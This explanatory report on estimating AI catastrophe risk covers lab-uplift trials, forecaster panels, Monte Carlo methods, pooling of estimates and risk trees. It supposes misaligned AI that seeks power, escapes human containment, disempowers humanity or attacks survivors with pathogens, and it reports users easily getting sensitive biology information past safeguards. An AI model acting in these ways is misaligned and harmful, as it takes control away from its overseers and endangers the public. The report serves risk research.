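If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, this result should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. However, when the institute later surveyed a different group, the median for a similar outcome in 2028 was again 0.3%. The groups may have differed. The experts who imagined AI passing the test by early 2026 may also have imagined that it would be much better at everything else, and so given a high probability. The 1.5% therefore does not show how much of the risk the tested ability itself would cause.

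### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Their organization, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus. They received objectives and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The developers' filters against dangerous requests were switched off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

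In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 69% of the AI group succeeded at one core task, compared with 55% of the internet group, and people with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

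So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Still, it provides some evidence against large effects. A standard calculation from the numbers who finished gives a range for the difference between the groups, from 10 percentage points in favor of the internet to 7 points in favor of AI. The 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario therefore looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025, under these conditions and within eight weeks.

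Unlike a real attacker, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, which made their work easier. But an attacker could have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models in the study are now well over a year old.

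Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This is only one trial, but it suggests caution about models that rely on specialists' judgment alone for these inputs.

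The results changed the forecasters' estimates of the overall risk only slightly. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues defined such an outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and included accidental releases.

The researchers also asked forecasters how different results in a future trial would change their estimates. The median estimate would be 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group did, and 1.3% if half the participants did. A fivefold increase in beginners' success would little more than double the risk, and a tenfold increase would roughly quadruple it. Both estimates fit the view that about a third of the baseline risk rises in proportion to beginners' success, while the rest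 comes from sources such as skilled attackers and laboratory accidents. Multiplying the whole baseline by five would give 1.5%, more than twice the forecasters' 0.7%.

These studies are not independent, because Righetti wrote the risk model and also worked on the expert survey and the laboratory trial. This overlap helps researchers compare results, but a mistaken assumption about what matters could affect all three.

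### What a test score can show

AI makes a much larger difference to biology tasks done on a computer than to work at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

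*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both trials, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. There are several likely reasons. Experts write most test questions and know which details to include, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in that trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

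Users may also fail to use AI as well as they could. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. These results suggest that beginners could gain more from the same models as they become better at using them.

A test score cannot simply replace one factor in a chain. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people can make a sound plan without AI, and that 2 of those 10 can carry it out. With AI, 40 of the 100 can make a sound plan. Multiplying 40% by the old 20% success rate predicts 8 successes. But the 30 extra people needed help with the plan, so they are probably less skilled in the laboratory. If only 1 of them can carry it out, the total is 3, so AI has quadrupled the number of people with a sound plan but raised the number who succeed by only half. Something similar may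 have happened in the laboratory trial, where people with AI got further on most steps but were no more likely to finish all the core tasks.

A test of knowledge could also underestimate the risk by missing a system's ability to do the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, a model wrote and ran a working procedure on a laboratory robot. If attackers could rely on such machines, their lack of practical skill would matter less, and trials in which beginners do everything by hand would underestimate the attackers' chance of success.

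Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, not as its result. A score doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how well defenses would work. Low scores used to be informative, because an AI model that scored below experts was unlikely to help anyone much. Righetti notes in a 2026 essay for the evaluation organization METR that companies could once use such scores to help rule out danger, but that AI now outperforms experts on most biology tests. A high score doesn't show how much an AI model would help an attacker, so researchers need trials with people to measure that.

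Those trials are slow, and four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site study. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean. He also wants trials with teams of experts, which are harder to organize. A trial with beginners cannot show whether AI would help a skilled group make something worse than any known disease.

Estimates for safeguards need testing as well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from AI models despite the developers' safeguards. This is a reason to doubt that safeguards at the time would have removed 90% of the added risk, although the study did not test suppliers' checks on orders, and developers may have improved their protections since.

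### From mass deaths to existential catastrophe

None of this evidence covers the end of the branch, existential catastrophe. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in one epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and even the upper figure is about 0.1% of the world's population. The misuse pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also ends with mass injury and loss of life, although the paper defines existential risk separately.

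The expected number of deaths does not show how likely extinction is. One kind of epidemic might always kill a million people, while another kills 200,000 people in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and all eight billion people in the remaining case. Both kill about a million people on average, but only the second could cause extinction. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the probability of extreme outcomes directly.

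Some forecasts of extinction from pathogens exist, but little of the reasoning behind them is public. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. The organizers asked for the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in separate surveys and did not collect written explanations, because discussing the details might have spread dangerous ideas. The precaution was sensible, but other researchers cannot examine the arguments as they can examine Carlsmith's premises.

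The tournament's forecasters thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction when all causes were counted together. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 20% for a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and 6% for extinction. The median superforecaster put the risks at 9% and 1%. The ratios between these figures cannot serve as the last factor in the biological branch, because the figures include nuclear war, AI and every other cause. The catastrophe threshold is also thousands of times higher than 100,000 deaths, and most epidemics above that lower threshold would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

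The trials are also a poor guide to this last step. AI can increase biological risk by giving existing skills to more people or by enabling the most skilled people to do something new. Righetti's main scenario and the Active Site trial both concern the spread of existing skills, which could make epidemics more frequent without making the worst possible epidemic any worse. An existential catastrophe would probably require a weapon far more destructive than known diseases, or several disasters that compound one another. Trials with beginners provide almost no evidence about either.

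Biological misuse can dominate an estimate of catastrophe but barely affect an estimate of existential risk, because catastrophic attacks can be fairly likely while very few are severe enough to be existential. Suppose that the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 100,000 people is 0.6%, which gives a risk of about 14% over 25 years. Suppose also that 3% of these attacks kill more than 100 million people, and that 1% of those lead to an existential catastrophe. The table compares the result with an invented misalignment branch. For simplicity, it assumes that every existential catastrophe involves at least 100,000 deaths.

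| Over 25 years | Biological misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 deaths | 14% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe, given those deaths | 0.03% | 60% |
| Existential catastrophe | **0.004%** | **3%** |

Biological misuse accounts for almost three-quarters of the combined probability of a catastrophe, ignoring overlap, but only about 0.1% of the combined existential risk. Moderate changes in the last steps would not change this result much. If the 3% and the 1% were both 10%, the existential risk from misuse would be 0.14%, still far below the 3% from misalignment. The two risks would be equal if about one in five attacks that killed 100,000 people ended in existential catastrophe.

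An analyst who thinks that some attackers could and would aim at extinction should estimate that group separately. The group would make far fewer attempts, but each would have a much higher last factor than the average attack. Combining the group with other attackers would hide both differences.

An analyst who also counts pathogen attacks by misaligned AI in this branch needs a separate last factor for them. Unlike a lone attacker, a misaligned system could keep attacking the survivors for as long as it remained in control. The 0.03% in the table would be far too low for these attacks, even if the first weapon were the same.

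## Ranges instead of single numbers, and which inputs matter most

Carlsmith and the reviewers multiplied single numbers, although few of them were sure of their numbers. Carlsmith's range of 0.1% to 40% shows how much the total could vary, but not whether 1% is more plausible than 30%. Several later models address this with Monte Carlo simulation, the method SaferAI uses for its risk models.

### How a simulation works

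The analyst replaces each probability in the tree with a distribution, which gives the values the probability might have and how likely each value is. A computer then draws a random value from each distribution and calculates the total, repeating this thousands of times. From these totals, the analyst finds the mean, the median and a range, such as the middle 90%.

Suppose a chain has three steps, and the probability of each step is drawn independently, with an equal chance of being 10% or 90%.

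| Steps drawn at 90% | Chance of this draw | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The mean is 12.5%, the same total the analyst would get by using 50% for every step. The median is much lower, at 4.5%. Half the totals are 0.9% or less and half are 8.1% or more, and the median is by convention the midpoint between those two values. Seven draws out of eight give a total below the mean. A single step at 10% cuts the total to a tenth of what it would be if that step were certain, and no other step can exceed 100% to make up for it.

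### Three models and where their inputs came from

Alex Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-making program of the FTX Foundation. The fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It estimated a 15% chance that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

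Bates's inputs came from a survey of 42 people interested in existential risk, recruited through the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AGI would be invented, set no deadline, and added a question to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, the computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, so one forecast could combine the answers of six people. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%.

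Another contest entry, *AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, uses a Bayesian network with eleven propositions. It compares the problem to a murder case, in which the suspect needs means, motive and opportunity. A misaligned AI system would need enough power to cause a catastrophe, goals that conflict with people's, and a way around human control. Someone would also have to build it, which depends partly on the incentives. For each year, the computer draws 10,000 sets of inputs and runs the network on each. The estimated risk is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points.

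The 65% chance that AGI would be affordable by 2070 and the 65% chance that a workable design would exist come from earlier work by Carlsmith and Cotra. Most of the other inputs are the author's own, and many are described as placeholders that experts should replace. One of these is the 20% chance that the world of 2070 would be connected in a way that gave an AI system the "levers" for an existential catastrophe. In the network, a catastrophe cannot happen without those levers, so changing this guess to 40% would double the result.

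The two 65% figures may also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's first premise already covered both whether people could build the systems and whether they could afford to. The network treats design and affordability as independent, so both hold in only 42% of futures. If they always held together, both would hold in 65% of futures, and the risk by 2070 would be about 2.6%.

The 1.6% and 1.68% estimates are close by coincidence. Bates assumed that AGI exists and set no deadline, while the network's figure stops at 2070 and includes the chance that nobody builds AGI. Given that AGI exists, the network's estimate rises to 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100. The two models also average their results differently, which matters a great deal.

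*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain, built in the modeling software Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or select those of the few reviewers invited to assess Carlsmith's argument. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise and carry the spread through to the total. In one such run, half of the totals were below about 1% and a tenth were above about 15%. Users can also give weight to more general considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong.

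### Are means misleading?

Bates argued that "means are misleading" when analysts multiply conditional probabilities that might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The 1.6% is instead a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each of the 5,000 totals to odds (20% is odds of 1 to 4), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back to a probability. The difference between 1% and 0.01% has a large effect on this average, so very low forecasts pull it down strongly. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is 9.65%.

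Whether *Dissolving AI Risk* challenged the Future Fund's view depended on which average it used, since the fund counted only estimates below 7% or above 35% as major changes. In the forum discussion of the essay, several commenters argued that 1.6% could not be the overall probability. In the essay, 7.6% of the simulated forecasts put the risk above 35%. If the shares of forecasts are the chances of living in worlds with different levels of risk, the worlds above 35% alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

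A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation made the same point with a hypothetical bet. The bet pays $80 if an event happens and costs $20 if it does not, and the probability of the event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean probability is 25%, and someone who took many such bets would gain an average of $5 on each. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11, so anyone who used it would turn down a good bet.

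Decisions about catastrophes usually need the mean risk, because the expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. That probability should be the average of every level of risk the analyst considers possible, weighted by how likely each is. If there is a 10% chance that the risk is 50% and a 90% chance that it is close to zero, the mean risk is about 5%, even though the risk is much more likely to be close to zero.

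Bates borrowed the simulation method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations. They had good reason to look beyond the mean, as an example Bates quotes from the writer Scott Alexander shows. If God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilizations or none, the average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that humanity is alone. The average number of civilizations doesn't show how likely that number is to be zero, which is the question in the Fermi paradox. In a model of AI risk, the uncertain quantity is already the probability that people want to know, so they can average it.

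Another drawback of the median is that uncertainty about the inputs can push it up or down even when the mean hardly changes. In the Analytica model, adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's six numbers lowers the median total from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves, so being less sure seems to reduce the risk. The effect would be reversed if survival, instead of catastrophe, required every step in a chain to succeed. Suppose that humanity survives only if three safeguards all work, and that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The mean risk is 87.5%, the same as if each safeguard had a 50% chance, but the median risk is 95.5%.

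Bates's survey results follow this pattern. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%, and Bates presented the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. But both figures depend on geometric means of odds, which Bates applied to the separate answers to get 18.7% and to the multiplied totals to get 1.6%. With ordinary means throughout, the six averages multiply to 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the simulation. The small difference probably comes from questions that some respondents left blank.

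In reply, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds only as a weak preference, withdrew a footnote about betting, and said the essay was really about the distribution. There is also a reasonable case for this average when combining forecasts from several equally well-informed people, as some of the critics agreed. One critic suggested using it to pool people's answers to each question, then taking an ordinary mean over the remaining uncertainty.

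A few extreme answers can have a large effect even on pooled estimates. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates removed the lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The survey therefore gives little support for a risk below 3%, unless its most optimistic answers deserve a lot of trust.

### What the spread adds

The spread can still be useful because it may show that more information is worth seeking. In Bates's example, someone buys a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% for houses wired by a certain bad electrician and 1% for all others. The overall risk has not changed, but the buyer now has a good reason to find out who did the wiring.

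To see how much that could be worth, suppose that a fire would cost $100,000, that rewiring costs $5,000 and reduces the risk to 1%, and that the buyer looks only one year ahead. A 10% overall risk implies an 18% chance that the bad electrician wired the house. A buyer who doesn't know who did the wiring should rewire, at an expected cost of $6,000, including the remaining risk of fire. A buyer who did know would rewire only if it was the bad electrician, and the expected cost would fall to about $1,900. The information is worth up to $4,100. If every house had the same 10% risk, knowing who did the wiring would be worth nothing.

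Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and should prepare a strategy for each. That is good advice if the high and low values correspond to discoverable facts, such as how hard alignment is. A survey of single probabilities cannot show whether the values correspond to such facts.

One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research on the difficulty of alignment could move the second person's estimate close to 99% or 1%, but it wouldn't change the first person's. Bates's distribution shows how much the respondents disagreed with one another, so concluding that humanity probably lives in a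 low-risk world requires a further argument that one of the optimists is right.

The spread is also a poor guide to whether people can reduce the risk. Suppose three-quarters of respondents think safe AI will be almost impossible to build and a quarter think it will be easy. If they disagree about a fact of computer science, people may have little power to change the outcome. But the same distribution could arise because respondents disagree about who will build AI, if careless companies would find alignment impossible and careful ones would find it easy. Laws that keep the careless companies out could then make a large difference.

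### Uncertainties that move together

In the three-step example, the mean was 12.5% because the draws were independent. If the three probabilities are instead perfectly correlated, they are either all 90% or all 10%, though the distribution for each step is unchanged. The total is then equally likely to be 72.9% or 0.1%, and the mean rises to 36.5%.

The general formula for two uncertain probabilities x and y is:

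mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance of x and y is positive if x tends to be high when y is high, zero if they are independent, and negative if x tends to be high when y is low. Uncertainty changes the mean of their product only through the covariance.

An analyst who works with single numbers can also reach 36.5% by updating on the earlier steps. The first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the high value becomes much more likely, and the probability of the second step rises to 82%. If both happen, the probability of the third rises to 89%. The probability of all three is then 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%. A simulation that draws every step independently leaves out this updating.

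The inputs in Carlsmith's chain could plausibly be positively correlated. If AI turns out more powerful than most people expect, the incentives to use it will be stronger and it will be harder to contain. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and called this the strongest objection to applying it to AI risk.

Mixing people's estimates at random can distort the overall risk, as a commenter's example shows. Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each of them 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at about 47%. If one of their two answers is picked at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%. Nearly all the mixed forecasts combine some of Aida's low probabilities with some of Bjorn's high ones, and neither of them would accept the result.

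The survey data show a milder version of this effect. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates did not consider the difference large enough to invalidate the approach, but it matters more for decisions than Bates allowed. Someone who trusted all the respondents equally and accepted each person's answers as a set would put the risk at about 17%, slightly above the Future Fund's own estimate.

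Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why they are correlated. A respondent who gives six high answers may have a consistent view of how AI will develop, and mixing answers across respondents would lose that view. Or the respondent may be pessimistic in general, in which case mixing might remove some of the bias. An analyst who is unsure can run the model both ways and report both results.

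The Bayesian network in *Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* handles part of the problem. For example, it includes the fact that people who do not understand the systems in which they install an AI are more likely both to give it misaligned goals and to lose control of it. But the strengths of these links are still the author's guesses, and if several are too low for the same reason, drawing their values independently will not reveal the error.

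### Which inputs move the total most

A simulation shows how uncertain the total is, and sensitivity analysis shows which inputs are responsible. In a chain, the total P is the product of all the steps. If one step has probability p and the others stay fixed, the derivative of P with respect to p, meaning the rate at which the total changes as that step changes, is:

dP/dp = P / p

When the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, a change of a given number of percentage points affects the total most at the step with the smallest probability. Carlsmith's total is 5.1%, so raising the alignment premise from 40% to 50% adds 0.1 × 5.1% / 0.4, or about 1.3 percentage points. Raising the incentives premise from 80% to 90% adds only about 0.6 points.

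The six probabilities matter equally, however, when each is changed by the same percentage. Raising any one of them by a tenth of its value (from 40% to 44%, say, or from 80% to 88%) raises the total by a tenth, to about 5.7%. A report that ranks inputs by importance should therefore state whether it changed them by equal amounts or equal percentages.

Neither method accounts for how uncertain each input is. An input with a large derivative hardly matters if everyone agrees on its value. The table below starts from Carlsmith's original probabilities and replaces one at a time with the lowest and then the highest figure any reviewer gave. It leaves out Thorstad, whose figures for two premises were so low they would dominate the comparison.

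| Premise | Carlsmith | Change in total per added point | Range among reviewers | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 0.08 points | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 0.06 points | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 0.13 points | 15–80% | 1.9–10.3% |
| 4. Damage | 65% | 0.08 points | 10–95% | 0.8–7.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.13 points | 20–95% | **2.6–12.2%** |
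| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 0.05 points | 50–98% | 2.7–5.3% |

Disempowerment produces the widest range, followed by the difficulty of alignment. The lower figures for the first premise are now out of date.

Bates reached a similar result with a different method, comparing simulated forecasts with a total risk below 3% to those above 35%. Answers about incentives were similar in both groups, so knowing them would not help distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one. Answers about the difficulty of alignment and about containment differed much more. Self-described experts stood out only on containment, putting the chance that a misbehaving AI would disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

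Trees with several branches follow different rules. Suppose that a branch has weight w and that the risk within it is a, while the risk in the rest of the tree is b. The total is:

P = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The derivative with respect to a is w, so a change in the risk within a branch affects the total in proportion to how likely that branch is. The derivative with respect to w is a − b, so if the risk is the same on both sides of a node, the total does not depend on how the analyst divides the probability between them.

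### The AI Safety Camp tree

In 2026, a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteers work together on research projects, published an online tree for comparing people's views about AI risk. Users choose the disaster they want to discuss and a period, such as 30 years. The basic tree has four branching points:

- Does AI make the catastrophe more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
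- If it comes from one system, does that system have an internal model of the catastrophe, so that it could work out which actions might cause one?
- If it has such a model, does it expect the catastrophe that its actions bring about?

The answers divide the future into five branches. A missile-warning system that a government has trusted to launch nuclear weapons would have no internal model of the catastrophe, while a misaligned superintelligence that kills everyone on purpose would have one and expect the result. An intermediate case is a capable system that understands what a catastrophe is but causes one by mistake. The team had not thought much about such mistakes before building the tree, and afterward considered them significantly more likely.

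Users give each branch a weight and a probability of catastrophe, and the site calculates the total. It also shows the derivative of the total with respect to every input. Users who are unsure of a number can enter a range, and the site fits it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 100%. The site can sample all the inputs independently or calculate the worst case, in which they are all wrong in the same direction. Another tool estimates how much the range of the total would shrink if the user became more certain about one input.

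The tree's most distinctive feature is its "crux analysis", which compares two people's views one node at a time. For each node, it calculates how far person A's total would move toward person B's if A adopted B's number, and vice versa. In the team's example, A thinks danger from several AI systems would have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and B thinks 15%. Adopting B's figure would raise A's total by 2.2 percentage points, while adopting A's figure would lower B's total by 2.4 points. The changes differ because A and B give the branch different weights, about 44% and 48%.

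Agreement on one node can also widen the overall gap. Suppose that A and B use a simple chain of two steps, with these invented numbers:

| | AI seeks power | People fail to contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| A, after accepting B's first number | 80% | 50% | **40%** |
| A, after accepting B's second number | 60% | 10% | **6%** |

A and B start 22 points apart. If B persuades A about the first step, the gap grows to 32 points, because A was more optimistic than B about that step but more pessimistic overall. If B persuades A about containment, the gap shrinks to 2 points. They would do better to discuss containment, even though an argument about power-seeking might be easier to settle.

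The site includes ready-made worldviews for well-known people. An AI system generated these from public statements and the people have not endorsed them, so a crux between two of these worldviews is not good evidence of what the real people disagree about.

Several readers objected to the choice of nodes. Two of them thought that the questions about what an AI system models and expects had little to do with the size of the risk. They believed that a and b in the formula above were about equal, so the answers would not affect the total. Herrington's team replied that "AI" can also mean older and simpler systems, whose dangers are different, and that any tree meant for everyone will contain parts that some people find meaningless.

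Readers also listed questions they considered more important, such as whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree on a ban. Sensitivity analysis cannot rank these questions because it covers only the inputs in a tree. A user can allow for them when estimating the risk within each branch, but those estimates will then be correlated, because a ban, for example, would probably lower the risk in every AI branch at once.

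If the branch weights are fixed, positive correlation between the branch risks widens the range of the total risk without changing its mean. Suppose four branches each have a weight of 25%, and the risk in each is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The mean total is 30% whether or not the risks move together. If they are independent, high and low values partly cancel out, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. If a single unknown, such as whether governments agree on a ban, determines all four, the total is either 10% or 50%, and the standard deviation is 20 points.

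## Weights from panels of experts and forecasters

Users of the AI Safety Camp site must supply every number in the tree themselves. An analyst who wants more than one person's judgment can ask a panel, usually for the probability of the top event and sometimes for its probability within one branch. The organizers choose how to word the question, whether members discuss it, and how to pool the answers into one figure, and each choice can change the result a great deal.

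### Wording the question

A usable question states the event, its threshold, its deadline and the part AI must play in it. Small details of wording can decide whether an event counts. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

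Some questions ask people to predict other people's judgments, and the answers are easy to mistake for probabilities. Someone who is sure that AI progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the same panel, because of an error about such a question.

### Discussion and incentives

In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three such rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore say that a risk would probably do modest damage but might do enormous damage.

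The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also covered pathogens, relied on teamwork and prizes. Between June and October, participants refined their forecasts and explained them in writing over four stages. The organizers could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100 because the outcomes would not be known for decades. They instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts accurately. Earlier research found that people who do this well also tend to forecast short-range events well, but a group that shares a mistake can also score well.

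### Pooling the answers

Suppose five panelists put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The table shows the results of pooling these invented answers in three ways, first as given and then with one answer changed at a time.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | **2%** | **12.6%** | **2.9%** |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 2% | 12.6% | 0.7% |
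| Highest answer rises to 90% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |

The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Very low answers pull down the geometric mean of odds, as they did in Bates's survey, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero.

Experts' answers are often lopsided. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Either figure could accurately summarize the answers. Samotsvety (2024), a small group of forecasters, avoided part of this problem by publishing the individual answers beside the pooled one. For unintentional biochemical disasters, the answers were 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The group pooled them geometrically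 to get 2.6%, compared with an ordinary mean of 4.3%.

Medians cause a further difficulty in a tree, because the product of the medians is not generally the median of the products. Suppose three panelists each judge a chain of two steps:

| Panelist | First step | Second step, given the first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Median | 80% | 80% | **9%** |

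Multiplying the median answers gives 64%, but two of the three panelists put the total at 9%. An analyst who wants a panel's view of the top event should therefore calculate each member's total before pooling the totals.

### Four panels and their results

Rose Hadshar and the institute wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts, giving separate medians for superforecasters and AI experts. A catastrophe again meant the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the participants finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

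The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew on 339 experts. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe with the same threshold as the tournament's. The unconditional medians below come from a September 2026 article on the Greek news site Insider.gr, based on Bloomberg reporting.

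The Delphi study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the five years to late 2030. The table includes one of the 18, the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, under the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards.

The fourth panel, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, consists entirely of AI systems built for forecasting. They estimate the chance that AI will cause various disasters, from a thousand deaths upward. The economist Tim Harford reported the results in a newspaper in September 2026.

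| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2026 panel, experts | – | 62% | – |
| | 2026 panel, superforecasters | – | 70% | – |
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from weapons and cyberattacks | Delphi study, experts | 21% | – | – |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 2022 tournament, 30 experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
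| | 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 2026 panel, experts | **0.3%** | **2%** | **5%** |
| | 2026 panel, superforecasters | **0.1%** | **0.88%** | **2.4%** |
| | Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 0.5% | under 5% | – |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 2022 tournament, 29 experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

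The Delphi figure is a mean, and the figures from the tournament and the 2026 panel are medians.

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the same threshold were closer together in 2026 than in 2022. The experts' median for 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in the 2022 tournament and about twice theirs in the 2026 panel. The gap narrowed mostly because the experts' figure was lower. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 was ten times higher than in 2022, although less than five years remained until that date. The two groups of experts were recruited separately, so the comparison does not show that any expert became less worried.

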